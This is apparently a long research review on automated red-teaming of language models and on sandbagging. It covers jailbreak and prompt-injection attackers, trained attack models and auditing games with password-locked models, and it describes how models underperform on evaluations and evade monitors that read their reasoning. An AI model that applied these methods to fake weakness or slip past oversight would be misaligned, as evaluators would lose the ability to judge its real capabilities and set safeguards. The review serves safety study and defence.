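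Panfilov and colleagues use the same line to forecast the success rate of human red teamers, assigning them an MMLU-Pro score of 0.898. They predict a success rate of about 11% against a future model that scores 0.95. The forecast assumes that a person's ability is fixed and that they use roughly the methods in the study. The researchers point out that people can reuse a discovery from one goal on the next, which none of the four methods does.

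The formula is unreliable for exact predictions because it doesn't match the paper's own results for individual targets. Panfilov and colleagues fitted a separate line for each target and left four early Llama models out of the median. Among the 23 other targets with published fits, the median constant is 1.23, not $-0.79$, and only one target has a constant below $-0.79$. The median slope is 1.45. With these two medians, the formula gives 48%, 77% and 93% for the three cases above, where the published line gives 9%, 31% and 68%. In both versions, success rises as the gap widens in the attacker's favour. However, their predictions differ greatly for an attacker matched against its equal, which is what a team would most want to know when it tests a new model with a copy of itself.

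The fits are also weakest for the most capable targets. The line explains 82% of the variation in success rates for Qwen 2.5 32B, but only 31% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 29% for o3. None of the attackers came close to these two models in capability, so the data cover only one end of their curves. An earlier version of the work, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, covered more than 500 pairs and called the relationship a "scaling law", but "trends", the word used in the later title, seems a better description.

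The trends held on a second set of goals. Panfilov and colleagues repeated one method, PAIR, on ClearHarm, a collection of requests about catastrophic harms. Every attacker succeeded more often than on HarmBench, but success increased with capability in much the same way.

### What a capability score leaves out

The study used only unlocked attackers, so it measures skill but not whether a model accepts an attacker's task, which varies widely among released models. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 refused 56% of its runs, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 10% and the older Claude Opus 4 refused none. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 122B refused 62% of runs in one part of the experiment, none in another and 78% in a third. In the part with 62% refusals, it got as far as launching a second agent in 12% of all runs, or 32% of the runs it accepted. A study of unlocked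 models estimates something like the 32% figure, whereas a team using the model as released would get 12%.

Unlocking changed MMLU-Pro scores by at most 4 percentage points, but it lowered the largest Qwen model's score on an instruction-following test by 18 points. An attacker has to follow fairly complicated instructions, so the unlocked models may be somewhat worse attackers than one would expect from their MMLU-Pro scores.

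The capability score does not account for the target's safety training. All three sizes of Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 were much harder to attack than their capability predicted. The lines fitted to each target predict that an attacker as capable as its target would succeed less than 2% of the time against Llama 2 7B, compared with about 95% against Qwen 2.5 32B. Panfilov and colleagues note that Llama 2 was known for refusing even harmless requests, and that Meta appears to have trained Llama 3 8B on attacks. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. A weak model can therefore withstand a much stronger attacker if its developer trains it heavily enough to refuse, though that may make it less useful.

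Attack success correlated strongly with scores on every part of MMLU-Pro, since capable models do better at nearly everything. The correlation was highest for subjects such as psychology, health and philosophy, and lower for science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers rely on understanding and persuading people. This is plausible, and it fits the finding that more capable models play Mafia better.

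Another possible explanation is that the science scores are noisy. The models answered without writing out any reasoning first, which is a poor way to measure ability in physics or chemistry. Unlocking also shifted some of these scores in odd ways. It raised Qwen 2.5 32B's chemistry score by 18 percentage points, though it's hard to see how training on harmful requests could have taught the model any chemistry. Noise weakens correlations, so the science scores might predict attack success less well even if scientific ability mattered just as much. Settling this would require measuring persuasion directly.

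MMLU-Pro is poorly suited to current models because the strongest models of 2026 score close to its ceiling, where small differences in score become large on the logit scale. Moving from 0.50 to 0.52 adds 0.08 to a model's logit score, but moving from 0.94 to 0.96 adds 0.43. According to the published line, that second difference would cut an attacker's success from 31% to 18%, even though two points near the top may reflect flawed questions as much as ability. Applying this method to current models requires a harder test and a new fit.

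Finally, the study says little about persistence, since even the longest attacks took only eight turns.

### Attackers and targets from 2026

Google DeepMind ran a similar comparison with much newer models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker had to make the target use a tool unrelated to its task. In one, the attacker had to get a model that was booking a tutoring session to record someone's vital signs instead. The goals were deliberately harmless, so that a target couldn't resist the attack just by recognising a dangerous request.

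Each attacker was 16 copies of one model. The copies worked in eight teams of two, with up to 320 attempts between them, and could share notes and see one another's best results. The table shows how often each attacker succeeded within the first 150 attempts.

| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
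| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 93% | 93% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94% | 93% | 97% | 99% |

More capable models were still better attackers. Argon, the strongest of the four, outperformed the others against every target, while the three Flash models hardly differed from one another. Against Argon, the Flash models never succeeded within 150 attempts, whereas Argon itself succeeded 13% of the time, and 34% with the full 320 attempts. A developer that had tested Argon only with the Flash models might have concluded that it was immune.

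How well a developer has trained a model to resist hidden instructions seems to matter at least as much as how capable the model is. If the capability gap between attacker and target alone determined success, every model should do about equally well against a copy of itself, but the success rate was 83% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 18% for 3.7 Flash, 27% for 3.8 Flash and 13% for Argon. The three open-weight targets, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, do well on standard capability tests, yet even the weakest attacker succeeded against them more than 90% of the time. These results don't directly refute the results on jailbreaks, because resisting hidden instructions isn't the same as refusing harmful requests.

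Kurakin and colleagues also tested whether experience can make up for capability. They gave some attackers a library of strategies that had worked before, while others started with none. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the target, the library raised a 3.8 Flash attacker's success rate from 9% to 27%, while Argon succeeded about 65% of the time either way. The library therefore helped the weaker model much more, but left it far behind the stronger model without one. When attackers started with an empty library and could add to it as they went, 3.8 Flash reached 39% and Argon 95%. Both gained about 30 percentage points, so building their own libraries did not narrow the gap.

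In the transcripts, Argon's agents checked the shared results more often and converged sooner on promising strategies. They were also better at rewording messages so that they didn't look suspicious. Kurakin and colleagues compared five attackers' performance with their scores on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, and found that the models with higher scores were mostly the better attackers. The evidence is weak because there were only five models and one was far ahead of the rest, but it suggests that the link with social science may not carry over from persuading a chatbot to hijacking an agent.

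The forecast that people will lose their advantage has some support. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks from a public contest between human red teamers now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But people wrote those attacks for other models, and they might do better working directly against the new ones.

### Training a better attacker

A capability score can also be misleading for a model trained specifically to attack. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their framework might not capture this. The clearest case is GPT-Red, the attacker that OpenAI uses to train and test its own models. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and trained it against varied defenders that were learning at the same time, using about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for its recent production models.

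GPT-5.5 did about as well as human red teamers at attacking GPT-5.1 on scenarios from a 2025 contest when it could not test its attacks first. It did better when it could test them on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. On ten tasks that required getting private data out of a coding agent, both models succeeded on the easy ones at a similar pace, but GPT-5.5 then stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, so this difference comes from training and not from a larger model.

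GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6, OpenAI's next model, but OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on attacks that GPT-Red wrote. Some of the resistance could be specific to GPT-Red's style, and an equally skilled attacker with a different style might succeed more often. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 on types of attack and whole scenarios kept out of its training, and resistance to these was lower, between just over 50% and 89%. These attacks were chosen because they had worked before, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

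An attacker's performance depends heavily on the defender it trains against. OpenAI found that attackers trained against a fixed defender did well against that defender but worse against others. *SEMA* (2026) reports that larger attackers did better when the training defender stayed the same, and that a tougher defender also produced a better attacker. When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen attacker trained against Llama 3.1 8B instead of Llama 3.2 3B, its success on HarmBench rose by 18.7%.

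An opponent can also be too strong for an attacker to learn from. *Climbing the Hill (2026)* describes attackers that trained first on GPT-5-nano, a weak target, and then on the much stronger GPT-5.6 Terra. Their success rate against Terra stayed below 2% because they won too rarely to learn from it. Attackers that first trained on GPT-5.6 Luna, which is closer to Terra, won occasionally and could learn from those wins. A capability gap can therefore make an attacker's attacks fail and also prevent it from learning better ones.

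Attack skills learned in training can carry over to new goals. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), trained attackers beat an untrained Qwen 3 8B on goals that hadn't appeared in training, even under a different scoring method. Adding a reward for varied attacks sometimes helped, but in some runs it made training collapse and left a very poor attacker.

*SEMA* is unusual in training for persistence as well as success. Its reward accounts for intent drift, in which the attacker's messages move away from the original goal over the conversation. Otherwise, an attacker could raise its score by steering towards a topic that the target will readily discuss.

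### Reasoning models as attackers

Most of these systems surround the attacker with a lot of machinery. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) tested how well a model does with almost none. The attackers were four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Each received a system prompt with a harmful goal and advice on how to pursue it, then talked to a target model for ten turns without further help. The test covered 70 goals and nine targets, and three other models scored every reply from 0 to 5 for harm.

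The paper's headline success rate of 97.14% means that for 68 of the 70 goals, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced a reply with the top score. The chance that a given conversation would succeed was much lower. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, gave a top-scoring reply on only 2 of the 70 goals, even with four attackers trying. The table compares the attackers, counting a goal as achieved if any target gave a top-scoring reply.

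| Attacker | Goals achieved | Average harm score | Target refusals | Usual behaviour after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 1.85 | 1,236 | Refused to go on, or summarised the replies |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% | 2.19 | 1,014 | Asked for more detail |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 1.70 | 801 | Thanked the target and stopped asking |
| Qwen 3 235B | 13% | 0.55 | 2,003 | Rarely succeeded |

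DeepSeek-R1 and Grok achieved almost the same number of goals but behaved very differently afterwards. Once a target had given in, R1 often recognised that a jailbreak had taken place, cited ethical concerns and abandoned the adversarial role it had accepted. Gemini seemed to treat the first harmful answer as enough. Only Grok kept pursuing the goal, so its targets' replies stayed harmful or became more so as the conversation went on.

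An attacker's withdrawal after its first success matters more for some tests than for others. One success is enough to show that a target can be broken, and R1 was the best attacker for that purpose. But a test of how much help a determined criminal could get will underestimate that help if the attacker withdraws after one success, so Grok was the better choice there.

Qwen 3's failures had more to do with holding the role than with general ability. It often told the target which questions it planned to ask or explained its strategy, despite instructions not to, and the targets then refused. It also became confused about which side it was on and tried to prevent a jailbreak instead of carrying one out. This resembles echoing, since the attacker had taken up the target's job. Qwen 3 is a large model, with 235 billion parameters, and a knowledge test would not have revealed either problem.

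Hagendorff and colleagues argue that reasoning is essential to these attacks. As a control, they used DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't write out its reasoning before replying, as an attacker on ten of the goals. Its average harm score was 0.89, and only 4 of the targets' 900 replies got the top score. Its average was far below R1's but above the 0.55 of Qwen 3, which does reason, though the comparison is rough because the goals weren't the same. Reasoning may well help a model that holds the role, but it clearly isn't sufficient, and results from one non-reasoning model can't establish that it is necessary.

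When the system prompt contained only a brief order to jailbreak the target, the attackers didn't appear able to do it, and the persuasion they used with the full prompt mostly followed its suggestions. A small change to the target's messages had a similarly large effect. When the researchers gave the target a reminder to refuse harmful requests with every message, R1's average harm score fell from 1.84 to 0.86 on a subset of the goals, about the same as DeepSeek-V3's score without the reminder.

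Extending conversations beyond ten turns didn't raise the attackers' success in the researchers' tests, and all but Grok reached their highest harm score before the tenth turn. This could mean that persistence adds little once an attacker is skilled enough. It could also mean that the attackers had stopped trying by then, as R1 and Gemini often had, so extra turns wouldn't help.

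## Holding the role of an underperformer in sandbagging tests

A model playing an underperformer has to fail on purpose while appearing to try, whereas a simulated attacker fails at its role once it stops trying. Developers use tests of dangerous skills, such as hacking, to decide what safeguards a model needs, so sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, could lead them to release a dangerous model with weak safeguards.

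### What convincing underperformance requires

In research notes from July 2025, Bloom and Cooney of UK AISI write that the role requires a model to identify when to underperform, fall short by a plausible amount, and do this consistently across several runs of the same test.

A model playing an underperformer has to control when it does badly, because a model that does badly everywhere, including in ordinary use, isn't concealing anything useful. It also has to control how badly it does, because a very low score can itself be suspicious. On questions with four options, random guessing gets about 25% right, so a model that gets 2% right must know most of the answers.

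To see why consistency is hard, suppose a model can normally answer 80% of a test correctly but aims for 40%. It forgets the role on a fifth of the questions and answers those as well as it can. If $c$ is its normal score, $t$ is its target and $q$ is the share of questions on which it forgets, its expected score is

$$s = (1-q)\,t + q\,c$$

which gives $0.8 \times 40\% + 0.2 \times 80\% = 48\%$. The model still hides much of its ability, but where the lapses fall could give it away. If it answers 100 questions in one conversation and loses the role for the last 20, it gets 32 of the first 80 right and 16 of the last 20. Its accuracy doubles near the end, although the total looks unremarkable.

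Repeated runs make the role harder still. If a model can answer 80% of a test but has to score 40%, it must miss half of the questions it can answer. Even if it does this without lapses, choosing which ones to miss at random in each run gives it a $1 - 0.5^5$, or about 97%, chance of answering any question it knows correctly at least once in five runs. Over the five runs it would therefore reveal that it can answer about 77.5% of the test. A model that could answer only 40% would keep failing many of the same questions.

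### Small models told to underperform

In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) told three small models to underperform and to answer as a much weaker model would. The questions came from four MMLU-Pro subjects and had ten options each, so guessing would get 10% right. Cacioli was looking for scores well below chance, which clinical tests use as a sign that someone is faking an impairment. None of the models scored below chance in any subject.

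Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, mostly did not follow the instruction. Between 61% and 89% of their answers stayed the same, depending on the subject. Llama 3 8B did get worse, and Cacioli examined how in a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026). On 2,000 questions, Llama's score fell from 38.0% to 21.7%, while Qwen's fell by 1.3 points and Phi's by 2.5.

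Llama's answers mostly did not depend on the questions. It chose option E about half the time, even after Cacioli rotated the options so that E held a different answer. With the options rotated, it scored 72.1% when E was correct and 4.3% when A was. The instruction to underperform made it do much better than usual on the questions where E was correct. A score of 21.7% looks plausible for a weak model, but the high share of E answers would look odd to anyone who counted them.

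In the first study, Cacioli also told the models to pick the option least likely to be correct. Qwen's score then fell to between 2.4% and 12.0%, depending on the subject, and Phi's to between 3.0% and 8.4%. Both could therefore identify right answers and avoid them, but they didn't do so when told simply to underperform. They may have resisted the request or not understood it. Llama accepted the role but never scored clearly below chance, even with the more specific instruction. The three models are of roughly similar size, but two failed to accept or understand the role and one lacked the skill to play it, so parameter count alone would have been little help in predicting these results.

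### Aiming at a set score

*AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of controlled underperformance. According to Cacioli's summary, frontier models could do worse on evaluations of dangerous capabilities while keeping their general performance, and the model or the people running it could shape its scores arbitrarily. Newer measurements suggest that a prompt alone gives much less control.

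Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, asked models to answer four-option multiple-choice questions at a given percentage of their normal ability. The table shows the models' scores.

| Requested share of normal score | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% | 90.2% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% | About 90% |
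| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% | About 90% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% | 89.6% |
| 30% | 5.2% | 1.2% | – |
| 20% | 1.2% | – | – |

Qwen's score hardly changed as the requested performance level fell. Claude's score didn't drop until the requested level went from 60% to 40%, and then it fell to about the level of guessing, although a faithful performance would have scored about 39%. At the lowest requested levels, Claude and Gemini both got only 3 of 250 questions right. The least common correct answer in the test was D, at 23.7%, so always choosing D would have produced a much higher score. Claude and Gemini must have been using their knowledge of the right answers to avoid them.

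The sudden drop may come from the models treating each question separately. A model aiming for 60% is more likely than not to be right on any particular question, so it answers every question correctly. With a target of 40%, it's more likely than not to be wrong, so it answers every question incorrectly. Gan and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits where the drop occurs. If it's right, a model would need some way of coordinating its answers across the whole test to hit a target.

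Giving GPT-5.6 a character to play worked better than giving it a number. It still scored 97.6% when told to imitate a weak model, but only 32% when told to answer as a beginner student, with its answers spread fairly evenly over the four letters. Gan and colleagues call this drop natural-looking. But Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest model they used to measure question difficulty, scored 51% on this part of the test. GPT-5.6 therefore overacted the role, scoring much lower than a tiny model that was trying to answer correctly. The beginner-student instruction lowered Qwen 3.5 4B's score only to 83.5%.

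Rewarding a model for scoring close to the target didn't work either. Gan and colleagues tried three versions of this reinforcement learning, and each moved the score by no more than about two points. To learn the role, the model first had to give wrong answers to some questions it could solve, but it didn't find suitable ones.

Fine-tuning gave much better control. Gan and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 4B on the answers of a weaker model, Qwen 3 1.7B, and then varied how strongly the training affected it:

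$$W_\alpha = W + \alpha\,\Delta W$$

where $W$ is the original weights, $\Delta W$ is the change from training, and $\alpha$ is a setting that the researchers control. At 0 the model is unchanged, and at 1 it has the full effect of training. After calibrating the setting on half of the questions, they aimed for 71.1% and 53.3% on the other half and got 72.2% and 55.9%, an average miss of 1.9 points. A setting chosen for these questions missed by an average of 14.2 points on two public benchmarks, though, so the same weights wouldn't give a consistent level of ability from one test to another.

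The trained model also made different mistakes from the weaker model, even at the setting that brought their overall scores close together. It solved 41% of the hardest third of the questions, compared with 15% for the weaker model, and missed more of the easy ones. It answered D 46% of the time, while the weaker model chose no letter more than 28% of the time. At the most extreme settings, almost every new mistake was a D. Two Llama models trained with the same recipe came to favour A. The models seem to have found the easiest way to lose points, much as Llama did when Cacioli prompted it.

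The trained Qwen model imitated the weaker model more convincingly when the task was to call software tools with the right arguments, where its mistakes closely resembled the weaker model's. Gan and colleagues found this in only one model family, and an attempt to repeat it with Llama was inconclusive. How well a model can hold the role may therefore depend on the format of the test as well as the model.

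(In this method the researchers choose the setting, so the model doesn't aim at anything. It shows that weights can produce a chosen score, which is different from a model deciding on one and keeping to it.)

### Llama 8B and Llama 70B at UK AISI

When UK AISI began its experiments, its researchers thought it possible that only larger models could sandbag subtly. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a prompt, adapted from work at Anthropic, that told it to imitate a very weak model, and were surprised by how subtly it could sandbag. The tests were mostly multiple choice, and the researchers counted an answer as sandbagging only if the model got the question right without the prompt and wrong with it.

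The same prompt didn't make Llama 3.3 70B sandbag consistently on any task where it reasoned in writing before answering. The researchers switched to a blunter prompt that didn't mention subtlety. It told the model that its core goal was to hide its abilities and that it should do every task very badly. The model's score then fell from 46% to 26% on 78 hacking challenges, which required finding a hidden string called a flag.

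The model still solved about half of its usual challenges despite an explicit order to fail. Its normal score of 46% is about 36 challenges, and the researchers found only 17 that it solved normally but failed with the prompt. It also played the role unevenly. It sometimes submitted "Fake flag" as its answer, but more often it failed in less obvious ways, such as by completing only part of the task.

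On multiple-choice questions without written reasoning, the subtle prompt made the 70B model sandbag at least as much as the 8B one, so the smaller model wasn't better at sandbagging in general. The 70B model also scored well below chance, which a truly weak model wouldn't, so it could take on the role. But it couldn't consistently keep to the role while working through a problem in writing. Bloom and Cooney don't explain why, but perhaps each correct step makes the next correct step more likely, in the same way that a few polite lines can turn a simulated attacker polite.

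A single pair of models can't show the effect of size. Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 come from different releases, so they differ in training as well as size. The researchers switched to the larger model for the hacking challenges because they needed one that could normally solve enough of them, and they also changed the prompt. A better comparison would give several sizes of one model family the same prompt on the same tasks. Even then, a small model that normally scores 30% on four-option questions is only 5 points above chance, so its sandbagging would be hard to measure.

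The notes show that 8 billion parameters are enough for some prompted sandbagging on simple questions. They also suggest that poorly acted sandbagging is harder to detect on harder tasks. When a second model read the 70B model's reasoning on the hacking challenges without seeing its instructions, it ranked a sandbagging transcript as more suspicious than an honest one only 74% of the time, where chance would be 50%. An honest model that can't find the flag also guesses and gives up, so a deliberate failure doesn't have to be acted very well to look honest.

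### Password-locked models

Researchers train a password-locked model to underperform unless its input contains a set string, the password. If the model scores higher when they supply the password, they know it kept the ability through training.

Locking a model removes much of the role's difficulty. A prompted model has to remember its instruction, decide which questions to fail and invent believable mistakes. A locked model has already learned from training when to underperform, and has seen examples of how. It has no instruction to forget and needs no private plan that it might reveal. But its success is weak evidence about whether an ordinary model could work out the role for itself.

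Training a model to sandbag isn't always straightforward. Bloom and Cooney report that the trigger's format strongly affected both how often their models sandbagged and how well they performed otherwise.

### The auditing game

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could tell password-locked models from innocent ones. A red team of three or four people from UK AISI and the research organisation FAR.AI prepared five models. A blue team of similar size had to identify which were sandbagging and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning puzzles, programming, hacking, graduate-level science and tic-tac-toe.

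A model counted as a sandbagger only if the password raised its score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one test. An innocent model could score no more than 5 points below the model it came from. The red team could also give either kind of model distracting habits unrelated to ability. For comparison, the blue team had Llama 3.1 8B, which it knew to be honest.

The blue team didn't know how the red team had made the models or what the passwords were. To win, it had to assign every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every innocent model no more than 50%, and support each accusation with clear evidence. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' activations. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours with the same five models and could also train them. Nobody told the team its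 first-phase results before the second phase began.

| Model | What the red team had made | Sandbagging? | Blue team's probability, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Devstral Small with odd habits of phrasing | No | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Llama 3.3 70B, imitating Llama 3.1 8B on many tasks | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Mistral Large, sometimes switching languages | No | 91% | 49% |
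| Oak | Llama 3.3 70B, imitating Llama 3.1 8B on hacking tasks | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that do nothing | No | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team classified only one of the five models, Oak, correctly. It accused all three innocent models and wrongly recommended Cedar as the only one fit to deploy. Its success with Oak was partly luck, because the team was most suspicious of Oak's results on reasoning puzzles, where Oak wasn't sandbagging, and less suspicious of its results on hacking, where it was.

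Cedar imitated a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, very well. One puzzle listed instruments and furniture, including five trombones and four chairs, and asked how many instruments there were. With the password, Cedar correctly answered 11. Without it, Cedar noted that chairs aren't instruments but then included them anyway, counted the five trombones as one, and reached a total of eight. Llama made a similar mistake and answered six. The red team had never trained Cedar on this test, so Cedar had learned a general way of being weak rather than just memorising mistakes.

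Yew was as weak as its performance suggested, and its answers came from the same model the blue team used for comparison. But the padding made it look like a larger model, so the team expected more of it and grew suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed. When evaluators overestimate a model's ability, its real failures can look just like sandbagging.

Prompting also misled the blue team, which tried sixteen system prompts, including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses, and looked for unexpected improvements. Innocent models often improved as much as the sandbaggers, and Cedar improved less than Yew. Probes of the models' activations indicated deception in Cedar on many tests, but the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on the results, partly because the distracting habits also triggered them.

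### One correct demonstration

In the second phase, the blue team trained each suspect repeatedly on a single transcript of a Claude model solving a task from a test. Cedar's scores rose sharply, above the level it reached with the password, and the team correctly changed its verdict. It also cleared Maple but wrongly cleared Oak, so it finished with two correct verdicts out of five, compared with an average of two and a half for random guessing.

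The team ran out of time before it could train any model on the hacking test, the only one on which Oak was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues ran this training after the game and found that one demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 points. They think this increase would have been enough to expose Oak, but by then they already knew which model was sandbagging.

The password raised Oak's hacking score by only 13 points, so the demonstration must have taught it something as well as removing the sandbagging. Innocent models could learn from demonstrations too, and Baobab improved by 10 points on the science test after one example, as did the trusted model on one set of puzzles. A jump in score after training is therefore evidence that a model could do better, but not that it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and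 recommend that developers consider such training before relying on a low score.

A role that survives questioning can thus still be easy to train away. Cedar kept underperforming whatever the blue team asked it, but stopped after training on a single example. Trained-in behaviour in the Sleeper Agents experiments and their replications often survived much more training. The likely reason for the difference is that Cedar's example came from the test on which it was underperforming. Training Oak on other tests didn't restore its hacking score, and training the models not to refuse harmful requests restored none of their lost performance.

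### Imitating a weak model and following instructions to fail

Before the main game, the teams played an easier trial with two sandbaggers and three unmodified models. The red team made one sandbagger, Tarun, by prompting a model to write flawed programs and then training on the results without the prompt. It trained the other, Beren, on the answers of models that were actually weaker.

The model Tarun scored a believable 41% on a programming test without the password and 54% with it, but its mistakes were less believable. It sometimes subtracted 1 from a variable for no apparent reason, or multiplied a value by 10, even though the original prompt included lengthy instructions to make errors subtle and plausible. The blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers by reading transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the models that weren't sandbagging.

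Taylor and colleagues conclude that models trained to imitate a weaker model are harder to detect than models trained on instructed failure. A model that invents mistakes has to guess what incompetence looks like, and its guesses can be as crude as Claude's portrayal of the manipulative queen Maeve, while an imitator can copy a weaker model's real mistakes. Cedar's skill therefore came largely from its training data, so its performance is weak evidence that Llama 70B could have sandbagged equally well when told to.

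The trial can't measure how large the difference is, because the two games differed in more than how the red team had made the sandbaggers. The main game also had innocent models with distracting habits, which Taylor and colleagues say made false accusations much harder to avoid.

### How realistic the game was

The red team trained the models to underperform directly through their weights. Taylor and colleagues say this resembles a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators more than a model that comes to sandbag on its own. A model that did so on its own might have to reason about when and how to underperform, and an evaluator could read that reasoning. According to UK AISI's summary of the work, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, real deceivers could therefore be easier to catch than the models in the game.

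But a model that underperforms for a purpose could also be harder to deal with, because it might adapt to attempts to draw out its ability, for instance by doing well whenever it suspects it is in training. Cedar and Oak had only a learned habit, which may be why one demonstration was enough to break it. Taylor and colleagues warn that this result may not carry over to such models.

They also doubt that their models understood themselves to be sandbagging. If they didn't, methods that look for signs of deception had less to detect than they would in a model with a deliberate plan. The probes did classify Cedar's activations as deceptive, which is some evidence that Cedar understood. Oak's activations, however, showed no more sign of deception when it was sandbagging than when the password was present.

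Two games with ten models and one group of investigators are also too small a sample to estimate a detection rate, and both of the final sandbaggers came from Llama 3.3 70B. The blue team's probabilities aren't reliable measures of its confidence, since Taylor and colleagues suspect that it exaggerated them to meet the winning thresholds. Two of the second-phase figures are 49%, just below the limit for clearing a model. Every test had clear right answers, so the games provide little evidence about open-ended work such as research, where no one can supply a perfect demonstration.

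### Evidence on frontier models

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that models can sometimes sandbag when prompted, but that researchers hadn't yet detected any doing so unprompted during evaluations. Part of the evidence is that an automated monitor searched more than 2,700 transcripts from the institute's own tests for models reasoning openly about underperforming and found none.

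According to the July notes, the search covered transcripts from January to March 2025, so it doesn't include any current models. The monitor, Claude Sonnet 4, flagged 12 possible cases of sandbagging, and human reviewers judged all 12 to be false alarms. In a trial on about 100 invented cases, the monitor had detected 84% of the sandbagging. But the prompt for those cases told the models to leave notes about their strategy, which a model playing the role properly wouldn't do. The search is therefore good evidence against open sandbagging in early 2025, but weak evidence against the kind Cedar practised.

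Anthropic used a similar check for Claude Opus 4.6. The company sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability evaluations, according to the system card (the developer's published report on a model's tests), which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). The sample included transcripts from a helpful-only version of the model and two partly trained ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the transcripts for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness, and for signs that the model had considered any of these. Mowshowitz says the check assumes that a model is unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it in its thinking, and he doubts that this will stay true.

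OpenAI's newer results partly support that doubt. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra (2026) says that the model could evade monitors that read its reasoning, though this finding came largely from tests that instructed it to do so. OpenAI also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. According to the news site Transformer, the system card adds that OpenAI probably couldn't catch Astra if it tried to sandbag covertly. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he worried that it was already sandbagging on safety-related tasks.

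Williams's worry isn't based on a measurement. But if OpenAI is right about its own monitoring, finding no covert sandbagging would be little reassurance. A model playing an underperformer would also have to do more than hide its reasoning. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could lower their scores on request, but the scores fell so far that the sandbagging could be detected from them alone.

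## How a weak simulated adversary distorts a risk estimate

A simulated attacker can refuse its task, drop its role partway through, or play the role to the end and lose. Only a loss in role is evidence that the target is robust, but a plain attack success rate counts all of these as failures. To separate them, write the measured success rate as

$$M = a \times s \times q$$

where $a$ is the share of runs in which the attacker accepts the task, $s$ is the share of those runs in which it stays in role to the end, and $q$ is how often it succeeds when it does. This assumes that an attack pays off only at the end, so a run that leaves the role never succeeds.

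The simplest assumption about $s$ is that the attacker has the same chance $h$ of breaking role at every turn. To last $n$ turns, it has to avoid breaking role $n$ times in a row, so

$$s = (1-h)^n$$

If the attacker has a 3% chance of failing on each turn, about 40% of runs survive 30 turns ($0.97^{30} \approx 0.40$). Ord (2025) proposed the same model for agents on long tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, with a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a person. This gives each agent a half-life, which for the attacker here is about 23 turns. Doubling the length of the attack squares the share of runs that survive, so only 16% would last 60 turns.

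If the attacker accepts 90% of its tasks and succeeds half the time when it stays in role, the test reports $0.9 \times 0.40 \times 0.5 = 18\%$. Out of 1,000 runs, the log would look like this:

| What the attacker did | Runs |
|---|---|
| Refused the task | 100 |
| Accepted, then dropped the role | 539 |
| Stayed in role and failed | 181 |
| Stayed in role and succeeded | 180 |

A developer who took the 18% as a measure of the target's weakness would underestimate it almost threefold.

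### Recovering the success rate in role

With a log like this, a researcher can correct for the lost runs by computing $0.18 / (0.9 \times 0.40) = 0.50$. This assumes that the 639 lost runs would have gone like the others. Without that assumption, the true rate could be anywhere from 18%, if all the lost runs would have failed, to 82%, if they would all have succeeded.

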